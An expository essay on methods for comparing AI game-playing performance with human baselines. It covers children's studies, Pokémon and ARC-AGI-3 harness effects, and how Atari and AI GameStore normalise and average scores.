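The same reasoning applies to the 40 ten-year-olds in the rewritten Pokémon forecast. If the organiser ranks them by progress, the range from the 14th child to the 27th has about a 96% chance of containing the true median. That is precise enough if the 14th child has three badges and the 27th has four. If they have two and six, many AI systems would fall between them, and the organiser couldn't tell whether those systems had beaten the median.

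### Children and AI systems in the same games

Most human baselines come from adults, but *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI agents from a 2019 competition. Players move around a virtual three-dimensional arena looking for coloured "fruit". The tasks come from research on animal intelligence and include going around a barrier, remembering where a hidden object went, and pushing one object to reach another. Both groups attempted the same 40 tasks, but the children had twice as long for each because they reacted more slowly and had to view the arena on an ordinary screen.

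On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%. The two groups did about equally well at finding food in an open space and at making simple choices, but the children did better on the other eight types of task. The two best agents still scored higher than about 22% of the children, a comparison that is more informative than reporting only that the children won.

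The study did not find that older children played reliably better. No age group differed significantly from another in the main comparison, although an alternative test put the nine-year-olds ahead of the six- and eight-year-olds. The children's results were more closely associated with how often they played video games with a joystick than with age. The study included only seven six-year-olds and ten ten-year-olds, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of age. Still, a forecast that specifies a child's age but not how much the child plays may leave out the more important factor.

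The researchers also excluded children who did not finish. They had at least partial data on 107 children, but only 59 completed all 40 tasks. They then removed seven who had failed at least two of the four easiest tasks, some of whom may have had technical problems. This left 52 children, fewer than half of those who provided data, and those who gave up may well have been the ones who found the game hard. The children also played at home without a researcher present. As Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge, a parent or older sibling could have helped, and a child could have played before under another name.

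Some results reflect the game's design more than the children's ability. Human infants can pull a string to get an object at about 42 weeks old, but these children, aged six to ten, did badly on the virtual version. The hook was so large that players could not see the whole scene, and the controls did not let them pull. Comparing children with an AI system in a video game therefore measures how well they handle the controls as well as how well they reason.

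A later paper, *The Animal-AI Environment*, reuses the children's data but includes all 59 who finished. It adds two agents trained for 25 million time steps on tasks from the test. One would have come 25th among 64 entries in the 2019 competition and the other 61st, one place below an agent that moved at random. All of these agents learned by trial and error in the arena and are a different kind of system from the language models that play Pokémon today, so the agents' results show little about what current models can do. The children's results will remain useful for comparison with newer systems.

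Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Exploration*, put children into mazes in DeepMind Lab, a virtual environment made for training AI agents. They built a controller that gave the children the same four movements as an agent. The children first explored a maze freely and then searched one with the same layout for a sweet. In preliminary results, those who had explored most, covering up to 71% of the maze, found the sweet in 66 moves on average, compared with 95 for those who had explored least.

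The instructions also changed how the children moved. When they explored freely, about 90% of their choices matched those of a simple search procedure that follows each path to its end before trying another. When they were looking for the sweet, 96% did. People told to win in a study will therefore play differently from people told to look around. Kosoy and colleagues predicted that trained agents would explore less systematically than the children, but did not test any in this experiment.

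The tasks in both studies test navigation and memory over short periods, so they don't resemble a long role-playing game. A child playing Pokémon has to read dialogue, manage a team and remember an errand from several days earlier.

### How long children take to finish Pokémon

The public argument over whether Claude plays Pokémon as well as a child relies only on one estimate from a game website and people's memories. Neither gives the median completion time for ten-year-olds or the share of them who finish.

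In *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, Bradshaw (2025) judged that Claude was doing worse than a six-year-old would and that the average human could finish Pokémon Red in 26 hours. The 26-hour figure comes from HowLongToBeat, a website where players enter their own completion times. One commenter on the post objected that the figure describes keen players who finished the game and then bothered to report their times. He said he would be surprised if even half of the people who have played a Pokémon game had completed it.

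Bradshaw accepted the criticism but defended the comparison, arguing that Claude is also committed to finishing and knows a great deal about Pokémon. That is a fair reason to compare Claude with committed players, but it does not justify leaving out the committed players who failed, as the commenter replied, or those too embarrassed by a slow time to report it. If only half of all children finish, and their median time is 26 hours, then only about a quarter of all children finish within 26 hours.

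Commenters differed in how easily they had played Pokémon as children. Bradshaw recalled finishing Pokémon Red in about 26 hours. Sam Marks, another commenter, could not get out of the game's first room when he was eight or nine because he did not realise he had to stand on the carpet and press down. He wrote that enough players had the same trouble that the developers made the carpet more visible in the remake, FireRed. Someone else received a Japanese copy of Pokémon Silver at about six, reached a character blocking a bridge, could not read what the character wanted, and gave up until the English version came out.

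These stories show that children of similar ages can have very different results and that people, like AI models, get stuck on trivial obstacles, but they don't show how common either is. Marks thought he would have had little to complain about if the claim had been about a nine-year-old. This suggests that the argument depended heavily on the age at which children can play that well, and nobody had measured that age. Another commenter wanted a livestream of one six-year-old playing without help, but one child's result wouldn't establish the median, since that child is as likely to be above it as below it.

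### How the two studies compare with published guidance

Burnell and colleagues ask for a large, representative sample of people who do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. They would calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms instead of comparing it with a single human figure. The highest mark they discuss is the 99th percentile, because the uncertainty in a maximum is difficult to quantify. They also want researchers to report the uncertainty in each estimate.

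*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, covers what developers should disclose about human baselines. They should state how many people took part, how they recruited them, and the participants' qualifications, performance, and test conditions. They should also describe any important differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. The standard was not written for games, but these items apply to them without much change.

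Neither game study has the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues recommend. ARC Prize drew its sample from one city, and Ying and colleagues drew theirs from one website. The panels are also too small to measure percentiles finely. When ten people play a game, each represents ten percentage points, so no result can distinguish the 91st percentile from the 99th. Both scoring formulas also treat the human median as exact, so an AI system's score does not reflect any uncertainty in the baseline.

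Both studies do better on disclosure. ARC Prize describes its study's location, pay, time limits and exclusions in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. However, its two participant totals differ, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the excluded participants only as a small subset. The paper also states that exactly ten people tested each game, whereas the public table shows between 10 and 54. Ying and colleagues give the size, source, age and gender of their sample and explain how they assigned the games.

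ARC Prize has also released recordings of people playing its 25 public games, and Ying and colleagues have done the same for the 10% of their games that they made public. Other researchers can use these recordings to calculate a different human reference level, for example by including the people who gave up.

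## Giving people and AI systems comparable conditions

Even a carefully measured human median is a poor baseline if the AI system played under different conditions. The conditions that matter most are what the player sees, which tools and memory it has, what it already knows, and how fast it has to act. Researchers can't make all of these identical for a person and a model, but they can state each difference and work out whether it raises or lowers the AI system's score.

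### What the player sees

A child playing Pokémon sees a moving picture, while a model usually gets a still screenshot, often with text that the harness reads from the game's memory, such as the character's coordinates. Of the nine open-source Pokémon harnesses that qingze examined, some described as showing the model only the screen also gave it coordinates and a map number every turn. In one, the screenshot never reached the model. Only one of the nine gave the model nothing but screenshots, and that harness had no memory, so its runs stopped at 100 turns.

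Extra text raises the model's score relative to the child's, because the child has to work out from the picture where the walls are. Showing the model still images lowers its relative score, as does the trouble models have had with pixel art. These effects don't cancel exactly, because a model can overlook what the harness shows it. In Claude Plays Pokémon, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 needed a key card lying on the floor of an office building called Silph Co. The harness had put a small text label on the card, but the model mostly failed to notice it or took it for an irrelevant character. It searched the building for weeks, using just over 50,000 steps.

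Poor vision is also hard to distinguish from poor reasoning. Opus 4.6 got stuck in Victory Road, which is usually explained by its inability to see the floor switches. But one viewer of the livestream recalled that it noticed the odd-looking tile and sometimes guessed that it was a switch, though it more often dismissed it as an item or a decoration. If the viewer is right, a sharper image would not have been enough, and a harness that labelled the switch would have done part of the model's reasoning for it.

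The difference is smaller in *ARC-AGI-3*, where every game uses a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colours. The grid has no small print or detailed artwork to misread, although people see it on a screen and models receive it as data.

### The Claude Plays Pokémon harness

David Hershey published a simple version of his harness that takes a screenshot, reads some information from the game's memory and sends both to Claude, which replies with button presses. The livestream version added a store of notes, a navigation tool and a second copy of Claude. This "Critic Claude" regularly reviewed the first copy's actions to help keep it from getting stuck.

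The harness changed as the models improved. By Opus 4.5, it no longer had many of its Pokémon-specific prompts, but it had started to mark as obstacles the floor tiles that spin the character around, which made one maze easier. The table lists the main changes up to Opus 4.7, the first Claude model to finish the game.

| Change | What a person playing alone has | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
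| New tool to zoom in on part of the screen | Can lean closer | Helped it read arrows on the floor, but it saw the Victory Road switches without zooming |
| New tool to store screenshots | Remembers what things looked like | Helped it recognise places it had not described in its notes |
| Longer queues of button presses | Watches the screen while pressing | Fewer steps for the same journey |
| Repeated presses of the A button in menus and dialogue | Could always do this | Fewer steps spent on running from battles |
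| Critic model removed | No second player | Less help when stuck |
| Visual hints and general advice removed | No adviser | Less help overall |

The zoom tool and stored screenshots made the conditions more alike by giving the model rough equivalents of things people already have. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 walked past the Pokémon Center because it had a blue roof, which marks a shop in later games. When it found the real shop, it checked its stored screenshot and worked out which building it had been looking for. Removing the critic also made the conditions more alike, because a child playing alone doesn't have that help.

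The longer queues make step counts from different versions impossible to compare. If a corridor takes 30 presses, a model that queues three at a time needs ten steps, and one that queues ten needs three. Converting steps into presses doesn't solve the problem, because a model with longer queues also gets fewer new screenshots and fewer chances to revise its plan. Longer queues also fill the model's limited context more slowly, which affects how much of the recent past stays in context.

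Nobody has published full runs of the older models in the newer harness, so it isn't clear how much of Opus 4.7's success came from the harness changes. Luck also played a part, because Opus 4.7 threw away the item that teaches Dig, a move for escaping from caves. Earlier Claude models had often used Dig when confused and lost their progress on the puzzles inside.

Comparisons between different companies' models are even less reliable. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) note in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that an early Claude model took 35,000 actions to complete a small section of Pokémon, while OpenAI's GPT-5 finished a game in 6,470 steps. The two harnesses differed and counted different things, so the figures don't show how much better GPT-5 played.

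### What a model keeps between turns

A person remembers earlier parts of a game without special effort. A model starts each turn with only the text and images that the harness sends it, and a long game soon exceeds what the model can take in at once. People who follow Claude Plays Pokémon have compared the model to someone with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories and relies on written notes.

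In qingze's harness, the model writes a summary every 20 turns, and the harness then deletes the full history, including the screenshots. The model also keeps a page of notes, which the harness gives back to it on every turn. This setup works only if the notes are correct. In an early test, a small model wrote that movement failed in every direction, and it relied on this note rather than the screen for more than 1,800 turns. A child who made the same mistake would probably soon try another button.

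The ARC-AGI-3 results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how much memory can matter. ARC Prize tested the model with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and OpenAI's software compresses the conversation when it gets too long. Neither harness gives the model advice about the games.

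Astra's highest scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, but it used different amounts of reasoning in those two runs. The table compares the harnesses at the same reasoning setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
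| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score by at least 35 percentage points at every setting. The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the Provider Adapter but changed it by up to 45 points with the Standard harness. Astra solved nearly everything when it could keep its reasoning, so much of what held it back on the Standard harness must have been the difficulty of passing on what it had worked out.

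According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare when given the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. Standard is better for ranking models, because the developers' features differ and outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter is probably fairer for comparing models with people, because ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad but could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

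Astra had much more help in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own code. For a maze game called tu93, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the guards would walk. The testers had no comparable tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### A harness that helps in one game but not another

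Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three of the benchmark's public games. A team at Duke University built one that let the model search its record of earlier moves and screens with Python code. ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public games, which the researchers hadn't seen.

On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without it. The TR87 result shows that the model could understand the grid and send valid moves, so the data format can't explain why it scored zero on that game without a harness.

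*ARC-AGI-3* uses these results to argue that specially engineered harnesses are not a valid way to measure progress, because their performance on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones. The two results only partly support this. According to the paper, TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness did carry over to a new game, and almost perfectly. The harness's effect ranged from nothing to almost the whole scale, so nobody can correct for a harness by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. The results also don't show what the model lacked in BP35.

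### What the player already knows

Models have read Pokémon walkthroughs that a child opening the game for the first time has not. This raises the model's score, especially in finding the way and knowing what to do next. In qingze's FireRed run, Fable 5 wrote down which creature its rival would choose before the rival chose. Later it recognised a minor opponent from his opening line and tried to recall his team. The game was in Chinese, but the model's notes used the English names of towns and characters, which never appeared on the screen.

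To see how much this knowledge mattered, qingze ran the same model and harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, about which the model seemed to know less. It knew roughly where to go, but in 763 turns and three attempts it never got past the first road, Route 29. In FireRed it had crossed the first road in both directions and finished an errand by turn 278. This fits the idea that memorised detail made the difference, but qingze ran FireRed only once, and Route 29 may be harder to cross.

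qingze found that telling a model to ignore what it has memorised doesn't work. It also isn't clear what following this instruction completely would mean, because a model that used no earlier knowledge couldn't recognise a dialogue box.

Knowing a game's walkthroughs isn't enough to finish it. Karten and colleagues found that models with no real harness made almost no progress in Pokémon Emerald, although their training data contained plenty of text about Pokémon. Giving an agent access to a wiki sometimes made it play worse, because it found contradictory advice or followed instructions for another version of the game.

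Fujinuma and colleagues address the problem by pairing famous games with similar but much less documented ones, such as Super Mario Brothers with the free game SuperTux. In their offline tests, the models came closest to the human record in SuperTux, where the best runs took 18% longer. Models clearly don't need memorised routes to come this close on a short level, but the result doesn't show how much such routes help in Pokémon, which is far longer.

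Private games protect only against memorised solutions. During tests on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the benchmark's number code, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. A model can therefore be familiar with a type of puzzle without having seen the particular puzzle it is tested on.

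People bring knowledge to a new game as well. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies, takes a key and opens a door. They then changed its appearance to remove familiar cues but kept the layout and the shortest route to the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

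| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace the ladders, key, door and enemies | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 minutes |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
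| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual cues are masked at once | About 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. The 20-minute figure is probably too low for everyone who started the last version, because many people gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others playing.

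An AI agent that learned by trial and error had no prior knowledge of what the game's visual cues meant, so removing them did not put it at a disadvantage. In an easier pair of games, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal pictures and 6,500 with the cues removed, while the agent needed about four million for each. People were about 1,300 times as efficient as the agent in the first game and 600 times as efficient in the second. Their knowledge of the world accounts for part of the gap, but most of it remained when the cues were removed. Language models differ from this agent because their training text includes a great deal about objects such as keys and doors.

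ARC-AGI-3 leaves out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". It keeps more basic ideas, including that objects persist, that they can collide and that some pursue goals. This removes much of the advantage of having played other games, but people still have some advantage. Dubey and colleagues found that people were hindered more by losing the idea that distinct objects are worth exploring than by losing the meaning of particular objects.

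### How fast the player must act

Many current models take several seconds or minutes to choose a move. The delay doesn't matter in ARC-AGI-3, because nothing changes until the player acts. It matters little in Pokémon, which mostly waits for the player, so qingze could leave FireRed running while the model chose a move. In an action game, the character would die before the model's first reply arrived.

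AI GameStore deals with this by pausing the game every second. During each pause, the model receives a description of the game, its own notes, and recent screenshots and actions. It then returns five lists of key presses, one for each fifth of the next second of play. After 120 of these exchanges, the model has played for two minutes, the same amount of time that people play live.

The pauses help the model by giving it unlimited time to process each position. Ying and colleagues report that many models took at least 20 minutes to complete the two minutes of play. But the model must also commit to a full second of key presses at a time, which is a handicap. If an obstacle appears after half a second, a person can swerve immediately, but the model can't react until the next pause.

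To check whether this handicap explained the models' low scores, Ying and colleagues looked separately at games that need little coordination, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy. The models did about as badly on these games, which suggests that slow reactions were not the main problem. Extra thinking time can't explain a low score either, so the finding that people did better is fairly safe. A high score would be harder to interpret, because a model that matched the human median with pauses might still fail if it had to watch, think and act at once.

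Fujinuma and colleagues remove time pressure in their offline tests. The model writes a list of button presses for the entire run. It then receives the result and edits the list, usually for 200 rounds. This is closer to how speedrunners refine a route over many attempts than to how people play a game for the first time.

The PokéAgent Challenge, described by Karten and colleagues, instead kept the game running while entrants were thinking. Entrants played Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym badge, which took the average human player 1 hour 22 minutes. The winning team, Heatz, took 40 minutes and 1,608 steps, using a small, fast network trained for this route. Another team, Deepest, needed only 649 steps but came fifth on time. If the game had paused between moves, Deepest's slowness would not have counted, and it might have ranked first.

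### Separating the harness from the model

Karten and colleagues describe each Pokémon-playing system by its model and by five features of the set-up around it (the harness): how it represents the state of the game, what tools it has, how its memory works, what feedback it receives, and whether anyone has fine-tuned the model. Researchers can then change either the model or the harness while keeping the other the same.

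In the first kind of test, five models ran in the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash reached the first badge in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The harness gave the models a lot of help. It could plan walking routes and had separate agents for battles, gym puzzles, getting unstuck and checking whether the main agent had completed a task.

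For the second kind, they ran models that had succeeded in this harness in the programming harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, where the models lost track of their progress. With no harness beyond a basic connection to the game, the models completed effectively 0% of the route.

Testing every model in the same harness makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't isolate the model's ability, because a harness can suit one model better than another. Suppose model A completes 60% of a game in one harness and 80% in a second, while model B completes 70% and 75%. B is ahead in the first harness and A in the second, so their ranking depends on the harness. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect the model and the harness together.

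Findings about harnesses also go out of date quickly. The PokéAgent results come from models released by early 2026. In tests by Fujinuma and colleagues later that year, three newer models reached the first badge of Pokémon Blue using OpenCode, another programming harness. Blue and Emerald are different games, but a model no longer seems to need a harness built for Pokémon to get that far.

### Whether a harness counts as outside help

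ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 with the view that official scores should use no harness beyond a short prompt that is the same for every model. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. Its human testers solved the games with no briefing and no tools, and a truly general system should be able to do the same. A hand-made harness also contains its builder's ideas, so a higher score may be due to the engineer's skill. Julian Bradshaw similarly argues that Pokémon is a good benchmark only if models can manage mostly on their own.

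The opposing argument is that the line between model and harness depends on how a company packages its product. *ARC-AGI-3* itself describes how researchers first added chain-of-thought reasoning from outside the model and how OpenAI later built it into o1. In this kind of reasoning, a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. ARC Prize also can't see whether a model uses tools on the developer's own servers. A rule against harnesses would therefore exclude a memory system that an outsider adds but accept the same system once the developer has built it in. Refusing a model any such memory would also give it a handicap that no healthy person has.

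ARC Prize has since moved towards this second view and now publishes Standard and Provider Adapter scores side by side. The Standard score is the better choice for measuring how well a model decides what to write down. Forecasts that "an AI system" will match a person should use the Provider Adapter score, because they are about the systems people can actually use, including their memory.

It makes more sense to judge a harness by what its builder knew about the test than to object to any harness at all. Software that compresses a long conversation is equally useful for writing a report and contains nothing about any game. A planner for Pokémon routes is outside help, even if the model's developer supplies it. The Duke harness is between the two, because its method of searching past moves is general but its builders had studied three games from the same benchmark. Its 97.1% on TR87 is fair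 evidence that Opus 4.6 could solve that game with a good way of reviewing its own history, but the score isn't fairly comparable with that of a person who came to the testing centre without having seen any of the games.

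## Scoring by points earned: Atari and AI GameStore

Many games keep their own score, so the simplest way to compare a system with a person is to compare their points. Raw points can't be averaged across games, because a beginner might score 30 in one Atari game and 47,000 in another, so researchers average human-normalised scores. The Atari benchmark and AI GameStore calculate and average these scores differently, and either difference can change how close to human level a system appears.

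### The Atari formula

In 2015 DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned 49 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, by trial and error. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula for its human-normalised score:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

A program that presses buttons at random gets 0, and the human gets 100. Subtracting the random program's points matters because some games give points for almost anything. In Video Pinball, random play earns about 15,700 points and the human reference is about 17,700, so without the subtraction random play would score 89.

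The human was a professional games tester. According to the description Grace quotes, the tester practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The human score was the average over those episodes. The tester used the same emulator as the program, with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload. The conditions for the tester and the program were quite well matched, but the human score measures the play of someone still fairly new to each game.

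### One result, two human references

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, proposed using world records instead. They found records for 58 games on Twin Galaxies, a website that collects high scores. Their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, averaged 7,385.4 points in Space Invaders, where random play earns 136.15, the tester earned 1,668.7 and the record is 621,535. Against the tester, the agent's normalised score is

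$$100 \times \frac{7{,}385.4 - 136.15}{1{,}668.7 - 136.15} \approx 473$$

and against the record it is

$$100 \times \frac{7{,}385.4 - 136.15}{621{,}535 - 136.15} \approx 1.2$$

The same play is nearly five times human level when measured against the tester, but only about 1% of human level when measured against the record. Nobody measured typical players, so neither figure shows how the agent compares with one. The record also partly reflects endurance, since record holders played for several hours, while the tester's episodes ended after five minutes.

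The choice of reference also affects how large an improvement looks. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained the agent with ten copies playing at once, it scored 24,183. That raises its result relative to the tester from 473 to 1,569, but its result relative to the record only from 1.2 to 3.9.

The gap between the tester's score and the record varies greatly from game to game. In Freeway, the tester's score was 78% of the way from random play to the record. In Space Invaders the figure is 0.25%, and in Video Pinball it is about 0.002%. An agent that matches the tester in all three games is therefore close to the best human play only in Freeway.

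### What averages over many games hide

When Toromanoff and colleagues scored the world records on a scale where the tester is 100, the records had a mean of about 99,300 and a median of about 4,400. Video Pinball alone accounts for about 85% of the mean, which would be about 15,000 without it. The tester beat random play in that game by fewer than 2,000 points, so the record of 89 million becomes a normalised score of about 4.6 million. Any game in which the human barely beats random play can dominate a mean in this way.

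Such outliers do not affect the median, but neither do most of an agent's failures. On a set of 57 games, an agent could drop to random play in its 28 weakest games without changing its median.

Capping each game's score limits the outliers, but then the mean depends on the cap. Against the records, Rainbow-IQN had a median score of 3.1 and a mean of 30.9. It was still playing and earning points after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, so Toromanoff and colleagues set its score for each to 200. These three games contribute about a third of the mean. If they had been set to 1,000 instead, the mean would have been about 72 for the same play.

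*GDI* (2021), which also normalises scores to world records and caps them at 200, claims that a mean above 100 shows that agents have reached the highest human level. This doesn't follow, because an agent that doubled the record in 29 of 57 games and played the other 28 at random would have a mean of about 102. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) supplies records for all 57 games, so researchers can at least count how many of them an agent has beaten.

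DeepMind's 2020 claim that Agent57 beat the human baseline in all 57 games avoided the problem of averaging, because a few huge scores couldn't hide a failure in another game. But the baseline was still roughly the level of a tester with two hours' practice. The median record is 44 times the tester's normalised score, so a player at the tester's level has gone only about 2% of the way from random play to the record in a typical game. Agent57 may have been far better than the tester, but beating the baseline in every game doesn't establish that, or that it was better than the best human players.

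### How AI GameStore made its games

AI GameStore uses new games to reduce the chance that a model has seen the exact levels in training. Ying and colleagues began with 7,500 titles from Apple's App Store and Steam and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then rated the suitability of each remaining game based on whether a person could reasonably play it within a few minutes, whether performance could be expressed as a number, and whether the game could be written in p5.js, a JavaScript library for interactive graphics. It also marked down games, such as poker, that need specialist knowledge.

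Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each of the 100 selected games from a description of the original. Automatic scripts pressed keys to find bugs, and the model fixed them. A person then played the game and asked for changes until it was playable and reasonably engaging, which took 4.7 rounds on average. The process took about half an hour per game. Ying and colleagues published ten of the games and kept the other 90 private.

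To check that the new versions resembled the originals, AI GameStore asked 25 people to play the public games and then watch clips of the original game and an unrelated one. Participants rated the similarity of the mechanics from 0 to 100, giving the original 86 and the unrelated game 17. An unrelated game is a weak comparison, but the high rating for the original suggests that the new versions kept the main idea of each game.

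Points are easier to use with this selection because every game has a numerical score, but it leaves out many games that people play for reasons other than scoring. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that narrative games, simulations, real-time strategy and quizzes are under-represented. The two-minute limit also rules out long games.

### The AI GameStore formula and results

AI GameStore's human-normalised score sets the median person to 100, as before, but limits the result to between 1 and 10,000:

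$$\text{score} = \operatorname{clip}\left(100 \times \frac{\text{raw game score}}{\text{human median score}},\ 1,\ 10{,}000\right)$$

Here "clip" changes results below 1 to 1 and results above 10,000 to 10,000. Unlike the Atari formula, this one doesn't subtract the score of random play, so a model gets credit for points it could have earned by pressing keys at random.

Ying and colleagues combine the scores from the 100 games with a geometric mean, the hundredth root of their product, because human-normalised scores are often heavily skewed. Doubling the score in one game raises the geometric mean by the same factor whichever game it is, so a single enormous score has less influence than it would in an arithmetic mean. The floor of 1 is necessary because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero.

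The geometric mean also makes the models' ranking less sensitive to the human medians, which are uncertain with about ten people per game. If a second panel's median in one game were twice as high, every model's score in that game would halve. All the models' geometric means would then fall by the same percentage, so their ranking would stay the same unless some scores hit the floor or the cap. With an arithmetic mean, the ranking could change even without scores hitting those limits.

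Each of the seven models played every game three times, with the game paused while the model chose its moves. The table gives each model's geometric mean score, with 95% confidence intervals for the full set.

| Model | All 100 games | Ten public games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.26 (5.93–11.28) | 6.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.74 (5.50–10.68) | 5.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.49 (5.36–10.28) | 8.99 |
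| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.07 (5.07–9.69) | 6.27 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.13 (4.44–8.39) | 5.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.91 (4.26–7.80) | 4.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.68 (3.39–6.41) | 2.53 |

GPT-5.2 did best, at 8.26% of the human median (the paper's main text gives 8.5%). The differences between the top six models are not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro moves from third place to first on the public games. The benchmark therefore shows a clear gap between the models and people, but it can't rank the leading models.

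A model's score on an individual game is rarely close to its average. Each model scored less than 1% of the human median in 30% to 40% of the games, between 10% and 30% in most of the others, and above the median in a handful. Those few were mostly easy casual games in which a simple strategy works if the player carries it out quickly. An overall score of 8 therefore reflects many games in which the model made almost no progress and many in which it earned perhaps a fifth of a person's points.

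The latest version of the paper adds one newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 12.46 on the ten public games in the programming harness Claude Code. Ying and colleagues compare this with 5.91 for Opus 4.5 in their own harness and conclude that a stronger harness can materially change the result. That may be true, but the model also changed, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The interval for Opus 4.5 on these ten games runs from 2.06 to 16.90, which includes the newer score.

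All these results come from models available by early 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen sharply since then, so AI GameStore's figures should not be taken as an estimate of what current models can do.

### Weak spots by ability

To find out where the models struggled, three of the researchers rated how much each game demands each of seven abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The next table groups 98 of the games by the ability they demand most.

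| Main demand | Games | Models' geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.51 |
| Timing and coordination | 38 | 8.33 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.94 |
| World-model learning | 3 | 4.24 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.59 |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.39 |
| No single main demand | 29 | 4.72 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that the models' main weaknesses are memory, planning and world-model learning, which means working out rules that the game doesn't state. The evidence that memory is a weakness is limited, because no game has memory as its main demand, and the average memory rating of 0.20 means that at most 20 of the 100 games require it at all. Models also did worse in games that demand more abilities at once, so a low score in a game that needs memory could have another cause. The contrast between visual games and those that mainly test timing is based on many more games.

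Some of GPT-5.2's mistakes illustrate these weaknesses. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, it kept trying to pour one colour onto another, although the game never allowed this. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped. In a game adapted from Angry Birds, it often fired horizontally without accounting for gravity, and sometimes fired away from the target.

### Ten games, three averages

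Suppose a model plays ten games, scores 30 in six and earns no points in the other four. AI GameStore's floor gives each of those four a score of 1. The first row of the table gives three averages for this model, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

| Scores | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six games at 30, four at 1 | 30 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Same play, but with a floor of 0.1 | 30 | 18.0 | 3.1 |
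| Six games at 60, four at 1 | 60 | 36.4 | 11.7 |
| Six games at 30, four at 5 | 30 | 20.0 | 14.7 |

The model in the first row could be described as reaching 30%, 18% or 8% of human level. The calculation behind the last of these is

$$\left(30^{6} \times 1^{4}\right)^{1/10} = 30^{0.6} \approx 7.7$$

The model plays the same in the second row, but its geometric mean falls by more than half because the floor is lower. Lowering the floor would reduce the published results too. If a model earned nothing in 35 of the 100 games, a floor of 0.1 would cut a score of 8.5 to about 3.8. The size of the reported gap between models and people therefore depends partly on the choice of floor, which is unrelated to how either of them played.

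The last two rows show that the averages can also rank improvements differently. One improved model doubles its score in the six games it could already play, and the other begins to score a little in the four it couldn't. The median and arithmetic mean are higher for the first, but the geometric mean is higher for the second. Rewarding a system for starting to score in more games is reasonable if the aim is to measure how general it is. But forecasting whether an AI system will play as well as a person requires the share of games in which it reaches 100, which is zero in every row.

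An average is easier to interpret when researchers also report the share of games at the floor, the share at or above the human reference, and the confidence interval. Toromanoff and colleagues publish the random, tester and record scores for each game, where available. Readers can use these to recalculate the average against another reference or find out which game is responsible for a surprising mean.

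### When points measure skill

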